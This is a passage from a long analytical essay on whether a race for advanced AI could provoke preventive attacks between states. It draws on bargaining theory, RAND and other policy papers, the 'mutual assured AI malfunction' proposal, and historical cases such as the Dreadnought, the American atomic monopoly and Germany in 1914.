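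Some concessions make matters worse because they give the other side more power, as Czechoslovakia's territory did in 1938. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, a state can keep making such concessions peacefully if each one shifts power only slightly. Bargaining can break down when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power suddenly. Giving up advanced chips might be a concession of this kind. A follower could perhaps agree to buy slightly fewer each year, but not to have fewer than it needs to automate its own AI research.

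### What nuclear weapons change

The cost c is relative to the value of what the two sides are fighting over. With the numbers above, if c is more than 0.5, attacking is worth less than 0.1. The state can get 0.1 by accepting one period of concessions and losing everything afterwards, so no expected decline would make it attack. In a nuclear war, c would surely be more than 0.5 for almost any dispute. On this reasoning, a follower shouldn't start a war with a nuclear-armed leader, however far behind it expects to fall.

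That is less reassuring about attacks that aren't meant to become wars. Suppose that sabotaging a data centre has a 10% chance of leading to a nuclear war, and that the loss from such a war would be three times what is at stake. The expected loss is then 30% of what is at stake, which is low enough for a large decline to justify the attack. Governments could easily misjudge that 10% probability, since nobody has tried sabotage on this scale against a nuclear power.

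The condition also assumes that a weak state can always avoid a later war by giving up everything in dispute. A government that expects the leader to destroy it doesn't have that option. If it is sure to face a later war and lose it, it will suffer the harm of war whether it attacks or waits. With the same d and p₁, it then attacks now as long as c is below 5, even if the harm from war is almost five times the value of what is at stake. Nuclear weapons do much more to restrain a state that can live with being weaker than one that expects to be wiped out.

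If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to defeat well-hidden nuclear forces, a follower with such forces has good reason to think it could survive being weaker. But its leaders would have to believe this too.

### Attacking on suspicion

The argument so far assumes that the declining state knows what is coming. Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists whose work is discussed in Political Violence at a Glance, point out that the shifts large and fast enough to cause war usually come from a decision to arm, such as starting a nuclear weapons programme. If the declining state could see that decision, it could threaten war, and the rising state would hold back, so there would be no fighting. War becomes a danger when a state can arm in secret, because its rival may attack without proof. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes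 that Iraq turned out not to have.

A declining state can have reason to attack even on weak evidence that its rival is arming. Suppose the state has a 60% chance of winning, which will fall to 30% only if the rival is arming. With d at 0.9 and c at 0.2, attacking is worth 0.4, while waiting is worth 0.46 if the rival is not arming and 0.19 if it is. The state therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is above 22%, so it may attack a rival that is probably not arming.

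AI is hard to observe in this way, because the same chips can serve customers or train a secret model. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger and argues that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Debs and Monteiro's argument supports the call for openness. Powell's account of 1939 is a reason for caution, because openness calms a rival only if the rival sees something less alarming than it feared. A fast race is also unlikely to be open. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects speed to make companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

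### Which beliefs about AI make attack likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. Its framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Most of these fit easily into the simple condition. The shift is the fall from p₁ to p₂, the cost is c, and a leader who thinks conflict is inevitable expects the rival to take as much as it can.

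The condition accounts less easily for how effective an attack would be, because it assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. Bombing a data centre might only delay a programme while its owner rebuilds, probably with much more public support than before. An attacker would therefore need to expect the delay to be useful, for example because the attacker was about to catch up anyway.

In a RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to the passages quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's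 advantage to last. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, starts from the same theory but concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

The less obvious finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have better means of attacking. Suppose that winning a war is worth 1, that AI has reduced the losses from fighting to 0.1, and that the state would win 90% of the time now but 60% of the time once its rival had AGI. Attacking is then worth 0.8 and waiting 0.55. A follower that would win half the time, with losses of 0.45, would get 0.05 by attacking, so it never attacks. These numbers are invented, but they show why a leader with a large lead may be more dangerous than a desperate follower.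 Some American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union on similar grounds in the years after 1945.

People who work on AI policy want governments to understand how powerful the technology might become, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the RAND paper that a government convinced of this may be more willing to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant is not a good solution, since they could then be taken by surprise and panic. But the finding is a reason to be careful with public claims like Bessent's, because Beijing may conclude from them that the American treasury secretary holds the belief that makes an attack most likely.

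Karl Mueller, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming strike designed by AI is not technically feasible, a government that fears one might act to prevent it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice in Spanish and English of another paper on preventive action, reports that not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. This uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and distance are unclear.

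The available evidence suggests that in early 2026 neither government believed a decisive moment was near. Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest. China's reluctance to let its companies buy H200 chips suggests the same. Since then, CNAS has recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would not commit the United States to an attack, but Chinese planners will have read the recommendation.

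### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and end by destroying data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The three think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this situation.

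It helps to separate the prediction that states will behave like this from the advice that they should. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
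| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives about 25%. The same figures also imply, though Delaney doesn't say so, a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. That is hard to reconcile with RAND's view that war is unlikely, although many of the attacks Delaney has in mind are cyberattacks and sabotage, which need not lead to war. The six-month delay is also about as long as the whole American lead by most recent measurements.

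The best-known case against the proposal is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubt that the proposal would keep the peace, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They don't find the threat credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to the critics, and Delaney collects counterarguments from their reply and elsewhere. One is that computing power is concentrated in a few places, so an attacker wouldn't need to hit everything. Another is that China could plant hidden code in an American training run, or just claim that it had, and leave the Pentagon afraid to use its own model. These counterarguments are fairly convincing if the aim is to delay a project by six months, but much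 less convincing if the aim is to stop it permanently.

The lack of a clear threshold is a bigger problem, because an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Rehman and colleagues doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. The counterargument is that vague threats can deter too. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets or drones, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. A state could also start with small cyberattacks, which would show its rival what it won't tolerate.

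The comparison with Russian jets holds only partly. Russia is unsure how NATO will respond, but NATO can see the jet. In an AI race, the side making the threat would also be unsure what its rival was doing, and Debs and Monteiro argue that this second uncertainty leads states to attack innocent rivals. Rehman and colleagues expect each government to watch the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity.

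They also point out that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone struck might be able to block the attack. The threat of attack would then favor whichever state moved fastest and hid its work best. Mazarr considers the nuclear comparison misleading because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by making a first strike useless, whereas the malfunction proposal makes striking first the official policy.

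Whether the proposal could work depends on how quickly AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. In that case, no government would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit, and it would have little need for the threat. If a breakthrough took days, nobody would notice in time. The proposal fits a transition lasting several months to a few years, which Delaney finds plausible.

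At least one state has already attacked data centres. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

### Can a leader promise restraint?

A state can influence what a rival expects with promises as well as threats. In terms of the simple condition, a believable promise would raise what the weaker side expected to keep later, and so reduce its reason to attack now. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, asks whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this possibility, arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

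Patell and Guest acknowledge that a promise not to dominate other countries may be hard to make credible. Governments normally make promises credible by exposing themselves to a penalty for breaking them, for example by giving their word in public. But the gains from dominating the world might outweigh any penalty a government could arrange in advance. An aggressive government could then make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it was strong enough and break it. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they benefited. Other countries usually punish a promise-breaker in later dealings, but by then they may have little power to do so.

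Intentions can also change. Chinese leaders might believe that the current US president means well and still worry about the next one, or about how sudden dominance would change the current one. No official has ever held that much power, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how one would use it.

A firmer approach is to make the feared action difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". A related idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI system behaves. Delaney suggests that such a system could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a replacement without the same safeguard, but doubts that the United States would accept so strong a constraint. China would also need some way to check that the rules were really in the system and in every other one.

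Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to make credible if a rival is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power. But few rivals are likely to be certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if it is, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy their government. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance of destruction. An imperfect promise of restraint that cut the 40% to 20% would reduce the total to 5%, which might be enough to prevent an attack. The promise may not have to last forever either, because a rival that expects to catch up needs it only until then.

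The case for restraint is stronger than it may seem, because the United States would give up little by it unless it wants to destroy its rivals. But restraint works best when the danger of attack is already moderate. A Chinese government that was sure the United States would win, and that it would not survive an American victory, would have the most reason to attack, and American promises of restraint would be least likely to dissuade it.

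### Preparing to come second

A state can also reduce its own reasons for attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever develops it first. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

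In the worked example, a state attacked when it expected its chance of winning to fall to 50%, but not when it expected 55%. Preparations that raised that chance by five points would remove the reason for war without any agreement or trust. Unlike a preventive attack, they would also be useful if AGI came late or proved less powerful than expected.

Mazarr recommends a similar mix of resilience and continued investment in AI, and formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Mazarr accepts that these pledges would not be enough on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little.

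These strategies clash most directly with mutual assured AI malfunction in their advice on data centres, because a country can't both protect its AI projects from attack and leave them exposed as a guarantee of good behaviour. Burdette and Demelash want data centres dispersed, hardened and duplicated, so that an attack would achieve less. Delaney notes that someone who preferred the malfunction approach would build them in remote places, where a rival could sabotage them without killing many people, and would stop short of the strictest cybersecurity so that the rival could see what was going on.

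Hardening data centres has a risk of its own, because it takes away the rival's ability to stop a project it fears. A rival that expects to lose that ability next year faces another sudden loss of power, and it may attack before the work is finished. A government that wants protected data centres would do better to build them gradually, starting while neither side thinks the other is close to AGI.

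## Earlier leads in weapons: the Dreadnought and the atomic monopoly

In 1906 Britain had the Dreadnought and in 1945 the United States had the atomic bomb, weapons that no rival possessed. Leaders in both countries wrote down what they expected to gain. Each country's main rival had the same weapon within about four years. Britain and the United States stayed ahead in numbers for longer, but neither got what its most hopeful officials had predicted.

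### HMS Dreadnought

Around 1900 a typical battleship carried four 12-inch guns and some smaller ones, and its piston engines drove it at 15 to 18 knots. HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and no intermediate ones. It could fire eight of them to one side, twice as many as its contemporaries, and its steam turbines could sustain almost 21 knots. John Abbatiello, writing for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, judges that it made all other battleships obsolete. An Italian engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had publicised the idea of such a ship in 1903, and the American, Italian and Japanese navies had similar plans, although the US Navy didn't complete its first two ships of this kind until early 1910.

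Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, pushed the ship through, but he doubted that battleships had much of a future. Ross writes in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher thought torpedoes would soon make coastal waters too dangerous for them. He wanted submarines to guard Britain and fast, lightly armoured "battlecruisers" to protect the empire. The Dreadnought would prove the turbines and the all-big-gun layout at sea. Fisher had it built in just over a year, about half the usual time, perhaps partly to stun rivals into hesitating.

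For a while Fisher thought the Dreadnought had worked. In 1907 he told King Edward VII that it had "paralysed" Germany, which had not begun a single dreadnought by that March. Bigger ships would force the Germans to widen the Kiel Canal and dredge their harbours, which he estimated would cost £12.5 million. He also reported a German admission that the British navy was four times as strong as theirs. Fisher suggested to the king that Britain seize the German fleet without warning while it was still easy, as Nelson had dealt with the Danish fleet at Copenhagen. Nobody took this up. Defending the idea in his memoirs, Fisher wrote that Britain had seven dreadnoughts ready for battle in May 1907, but it had only one, and the other six were unfinished.

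Germany began its first dreadnought, the Nassau, that July and had it in service in October 1909, less than three years after the British Dreadnought. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, at first saw a "golden opportunity", according to the historian Michael Epkenhans, whose finding Ferreiro reports in *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*, a review of a book of essays. If the old battleships no longer counted, both navies would be starting from zero.

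Fisher's critics at home feared the same thing and accused him of wiping out Britain's large advantage in older battleships. Sir William White, who had designed an earlier generation of those ships, also thought the heavy secrecy pointless, because rival navies could find out what they needed anyway.

Historians still disagree about whether the critics were right. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains that Britain deliberately kept its designs conservative in the late nineteenth century. Its yards could build warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's, so it could let a rival innovate and then outbuild that rival with its own version. Brooks's *Dreadnought* (2007) argues that Fisher gave up this policy needlessly. Early in 1905 only the Americans were working on an all-big-gun battleship, and they were making slow progress.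 The Germans would not consider a design with more than four 11-inch guns until they heard about the Dreadnought. On this view, another batch of older-style ships would have kept Britain safe and delayed the race.

Arthur Marder, whose history of the period long dominated the subject, saw the Dreadnought as a well-timed answer to Germany that made good use of British shipyards. Ross defends Fisher on other grounds. Britain had already ordered the faster battlecruisers, which would have made any new ships of the old type look slow, and the yards needed regular orders to keep building quickly. The old type also wasn't much cheaper, at about £1.5 million compared with an official £1.68 million for the Dreadnought. White, however, considered the official figure a gross underestimate.

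Germany wanted two capital ships for every three British ones. After it increased its building to four a year in 1908, the British suspected it of secretly building even faster and responded with a massive programme of their own. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) puts the totals in 1914, including ships under construction, at 45 British and 26 German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. Germany was therefore four short of the 30 its target ratio required. German leaders found it increasingly hard to raise the money, and Tirpitz came to regret the race.

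Brooks seems right that Britain could have waited, at least for a year or two. But somebody would have built such a ship before long, and the old battleships would have lost their value anyway. Britain's lead in design lasted less than three years, while its lead in money and shipyards, which didn't depend on the Dreadnought, lasted until the war.

### How long would the bomb stay American?

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in April 1945 that the atomic bomb should be decisive in winning the war sooner, and that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Two days later, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned President Truman that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually, although no other nation could build the bomb for some years (*Memorandum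 discussed with the President*, 1945).

The table's forecasts by Vannevar Bush and James Conant come from a U.S. Department of Energy history. The others come from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 1947–48 |
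| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA's predecessor | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Bush and Conant, who directed American wartime research, estimated that the Soviets would catch up in three or four years. They reasoned that any country with good scientists and engineers could repeat the work, since much of the physics had been public before the war. They also worried that an American attempt to keep the secret would drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts, so they proposed that countries exchange all their scientific information under an international body with free access to every laboratory and factory. Their forecast is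 the only one in the table that was too early, and it was off by one to two years.

Groves thought the hard part of building a bomb was the industry, not the physics. In May 1945 he telephoned an official of the chemical company DuPont who had seen Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death" at an ammonia plant in Moscow. On 1 June he heard from the heads of several firms that had built the American bomb factories, and he grew more confident. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls his mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way.

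The industrialists' estimates were more accurate than the conclusion Groves drew from them. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the one at Hanford if they already had the basic plans. Soviet spies had supplied a good deal of information about the American design, and the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium, exploded four years and three months after Carpenter gave his estimate.

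In November, Groves publicly estimated that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, assuming they worked in complete secrecy. A month earlier he had told Congress that it would take 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard a country tried and how little it cared about security. He doesn't seem to have considered a ruler who would insist on both secrecy and maximum effort. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the main obstacles, such as a shortage of uranium and ruined heavy industry, but that Stalin could overcome them by starving the civilian economy and stripping factories from Eastern Europe. The physicists' forecasts were therefore more accurate partly by luck.

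Groves also had a secret reason for confidence. An Anglo-American trust he helped run controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally predicted a longer monopoly, and the trust's control of uranium was probably one reason. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be reasonably plentiful.

The CIA's analysts made the same mistake, even though they had better evidence against it. From early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts discounted the calcium because they concluded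 that the Soviets didn't have enough ore for such a programme, but their ore figures came from prewar geological surveys.

The American project was quite a good timetable for the Soviet one, though Steury also blames the analysts for using it. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, and the Soviets took 32. In June 1947 the analysts calculated that if the Soviets had a small reactor by then and kept to the American pace, they could have a bomb in January 1950. That estimate was only four months late, and it was late because the reactor had started up the previous December. But the analysts treated January 1950 as the worst case and put the most probable date at 1953, because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium. They repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

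Many forecasters said "five years", but Gordin shows that some meant the time to a first test and others the time to a usable stockpile. People who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1948. A 1945 memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian handled the uncertainty better by giving a range of four to twenty years. It argued that since the monopoly would end within twenty years, the United States should try to prevent an arms race while it was still ahead.

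### What the monopoly yielded

James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, made jokes about it and conceded very little. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. In October he planned to urge Truman to put off talks on international control.

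The American atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, three months before he had an atomic bomb.

The American arsenal was much smaller than most people imagined. The historian David Rosenberg found that it contained two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949, according to the historian David Holloway, a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, though it expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people. The United States therefore couldn't count on its atomic monopoly to win a war.

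Some people still thought the bomb had saved Western Europe. Winston Churchill said in March 1949 that without it the continent would already have been communist. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) argues more carefully that the monopoly made Stalin more cautious about using force but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he did not want to look frightened. This fits his behavior in Berlin, where he closed the roads and railways but did not shoot down the transport planes. The Soviets also kept quiet about their 1949 test. Gordin attributes this to fear that the Americans would attack before the Soviet Union had built up a stockpile, which implies that Soviet leaders did not think the bomb was useless.

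It is harder to show that Stalin would have invaded Western Europe if the United States had not had an atomic monopoly. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people and much of its industry, and the United States would have been a formidable enemy even without atomic bombs. The monopoly probably did restrain Stalin, but he had other good reasons to avoid a war.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could catch up. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea became widespread after World War II, but leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think they never struck first. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) finds support for it well beyond a few extremists, especially in the Air Force, and traces the discussion into the Eisenhower years. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for a war to compel peace, and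 the government disowned the speech.

NSC-68, the secret policy review that followed the Soviet test, rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably wouldn't work. The Soviet army might survive the bombing and overrun Western Europe. Judged by the formal condition for attack, the war looked too destructive and victory too uncertain. Long forecasts like Groves's may also have helped keep the peace, since a leader who expects the monopoly to last until 1960 has little reason to fight in 1948.

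Trachtenberg also shows that the United States was strongest after its monopoly had ended. In 1950 and 1951, soon after the Soviet test, American officials felt too weak to risk a general war. By 1953 and 1954, after a huge build-up of bombs and bombers, they were much more confident, although the Soviet Union had had nuclear weapons for years. The number of usable weapons mattered more to them than having a monopoly.

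### Races that only one side was running

The United States had built the bomb because it thought it was behind. In the winter of 1941–42, officials feared that Germany was ahead, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

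Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use this case as an example of a mistaken sprint in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They accept that the scientists were right to start in 1942 given what they knew. The decision to carry on is harder to defend. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because of it. By then the bomb had other purposes, above all the war with Japan. The belief in a close race has also persisted. Sixty years later, Steury wrote in the CIA's journal that Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, although the German team had not yet got a reactor to work.

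The "missile gap" was a less excusable error. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many American experts became convinced that the Soviets were far ahead in intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. According to CSET's *Decoupling the U.S. from China Would Backfire*, alarmists had predicted 200 or more Soviet missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty.

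Better evidence had been available inside the government. The Army and Navy had disagreed with the alarming estimates, and President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* credits him with a better understanding of the nuclear balance than many of his critics, but because the flights were secret, he could not easily prove them wrong. Learning the truth did not end the build-up, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s.

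Belfield and Ruhl think both sprints brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. They add that the Soviets would have taken longer to build their own bomb without an American project to steal from, and the success of that spying, which Ord (2022) calls dramatic, supports them. But they choose cases in which the fear was false. A fair test of whether governments should distrust such warnings would also include cases in which a rival was ahead and nobody noticed. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was nearly such a case.

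### Copying weapons and copying AI

Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains who adopts a new weapon by how much it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Dreadnoughts were very expensive, but a navy could sail and command them much as it had its older battleships, so a rich country with good shipyards could follow quickly. Aircraft carriers required both money and a new way of fighting, and few navies have mastered them. A first mover can expect its lead to last longest when a weapon is expensive and also requires major reorganisation.

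Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying a rival's weapons has also become harder. They compare Germany's answer to the Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. German industry already had most of the skills and machinery it needed to build the new battleships. Stolen plans are not enough to copy a modern fighter, because so many of its parts affect one another and its design depends so heavily on the experience of the teams behind it. Germany's Nassau entered service less than three years after the Dreadnought, while China's J-20 followed the F-22 by about twelve years. Gilli and Gilli consider the J-20 inferior to the F-22.

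An AI model is easier to copy than a dreadnought or an F-22, because it can be stolen or distilled, so models should spread even faster than dreadnoughts did. The chips that run them, and the machines that make the chips, are hard to copy, much more like the F-22. This suggests that the American lead over China will be short in models and longer in computing power, which roughly matches the measurements. Britain was in a similar position after 1909, when everyone knew how to build a dreadnought but Britain could still afford more of them.

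Chip controls resemble the uranium trust, except that advanced chips, unlike uranium, can't be found by prospecting. But analysts who are sure that China lacks the chips for a certain model may explain away signs that it is training one, as the CIA explained away the calcium. Software is also easier to misjudge than missiles, which show up in photographs. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on trying to catch up.

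Forecasting a rival's AGI is harder than forecasting the Soviet bomb was. Groves knew exactly what the Soviets were trying to build and that it could work, and American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test within days. AGI has no agreed definition, and both companies and governments keep their progress secret.

The atomic bomb helped end the Second World War, when Japan was already losing and had no way to retaliate. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that coming first mattered enormously in that war and much less in the Cold War. The United States held a monopoly over the Soviet Union for just over four years, about eight times as long as a six-month lead in AI, yet at the end of it American experts did not expect their country's war plan to win.

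Much of that time went into making plutonium, modifying bombers and training crews. A lead in AI could be more useful if the AI did this kind of work itself, or if the leader used it for cyberattacks. Neither battleships nor bombs helped design their successors, so the two cases can't show how quickly a leader could turn a self-improving technology into power.

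## Wars expected to be short

Britain did not attack Germany while it alone had a dreadnought, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. Neither learned how much its lead would have helped in a war with its main rival. Germany in 1914, Russia in 2022 and the United States in 2026 did go to war, each hoping to win quickly.

### Fear of Russian growth

By 1914 many German leaders thought their chances in a war against Russia were getting worse. The Russian government planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40% in four years and was building railways that would bring troops to the front faster. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collects German officials' statements about this. On 18 July 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign ministry, wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then "crush us by the number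 of her soldiers". He did not want a preventive war, but he thought Germany should not back away from a conflict if one arose. General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had told his Austrian counterpart in May that waiting any longer would reduce their chances. During the war, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

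These men were comparing their chances in 1914 with their chances in 1917, but better chances in 1914 favoured an attack only if the war looked winnable with bearable losses. Van Evera argues that it did look winnable, because a "cult of the offensive" had spread through Europe. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much easier, as the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown. Yet a French deputy, Émile Driant, said in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, thought he could prove that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets than the defenders each minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. Foch left out that the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from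 trenches.

In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, the political scientist Jack Snyder points out that all the major continental powers began the First World War with offensive strategies, and that none of the offensives achieved their ambitious aims. He puts much of the blame on professional soldiers, who had their own reasons to prefer attack, such as larger budgets and more freedom from politicians.

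People who believed in attack also attached enormous value to tiny leads. General Joseph Joffre feared that France would be hopelessly inferior if the Germans mobilised faster, and Russian ministers expected catastrophe if they delayed. Van Evera calculates that starting first gained a country two to four days at most, in a war that lasted more than four years. The powers noticed signs of each other's secret preparations within about 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. The best case for hurrying was Liège, a Belgian railway junction that the Germans had to seize before the Belgians could prepare its defence. The Germans took it in time to advance into France but still did not win the war.

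### What the planners expected in private

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders knew in 1914 that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody, contrary to the view that they were sure of a quick victory. On this account, they provoked the war to dominate Europe, not because they feared that their enemies would move first.

There is good evidence that some of them did expect a long war. In 1905 Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, drew up a plan to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation and then turn east. Russia was weak at the time, after its defeat by Japan and a revolution, but *The Ambivalence of Learning* explains that rearmament soon ended this weakness. According to Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, Moltke kept the basic plan but became convinced that the war would be long. He took the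 Netherlands out of the invasion route so that Germany could still import goods through Dutch territory if it was blockaded, and he tried to stockpile supplies.

The War Ministry stopped him. Officials there assumed that modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the early battles would give up. Some offices of the German government therefore expected a long war while others expected a short one. Foley observes in *German Strategy and the Path to Verdun* that most historians who described a "short-war illusion" had concentrated on the General Staff and its head, which is a narrow basis for saying what an entire army believed.

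The historian Stig Förster has argued that Moltke and his colleagues knew the war would be long and very probably unwinnable. Mitchell (1998), reviewing *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg*, objects that Förster can't satisfactorily explain why Moltke then kept the plan and urged an early attack. Fatalism is a plausible explanation. Stein finds that the General Staff increasingly considered war inevitable, and people who are sure war will come may choose to fight now even at poor odds.

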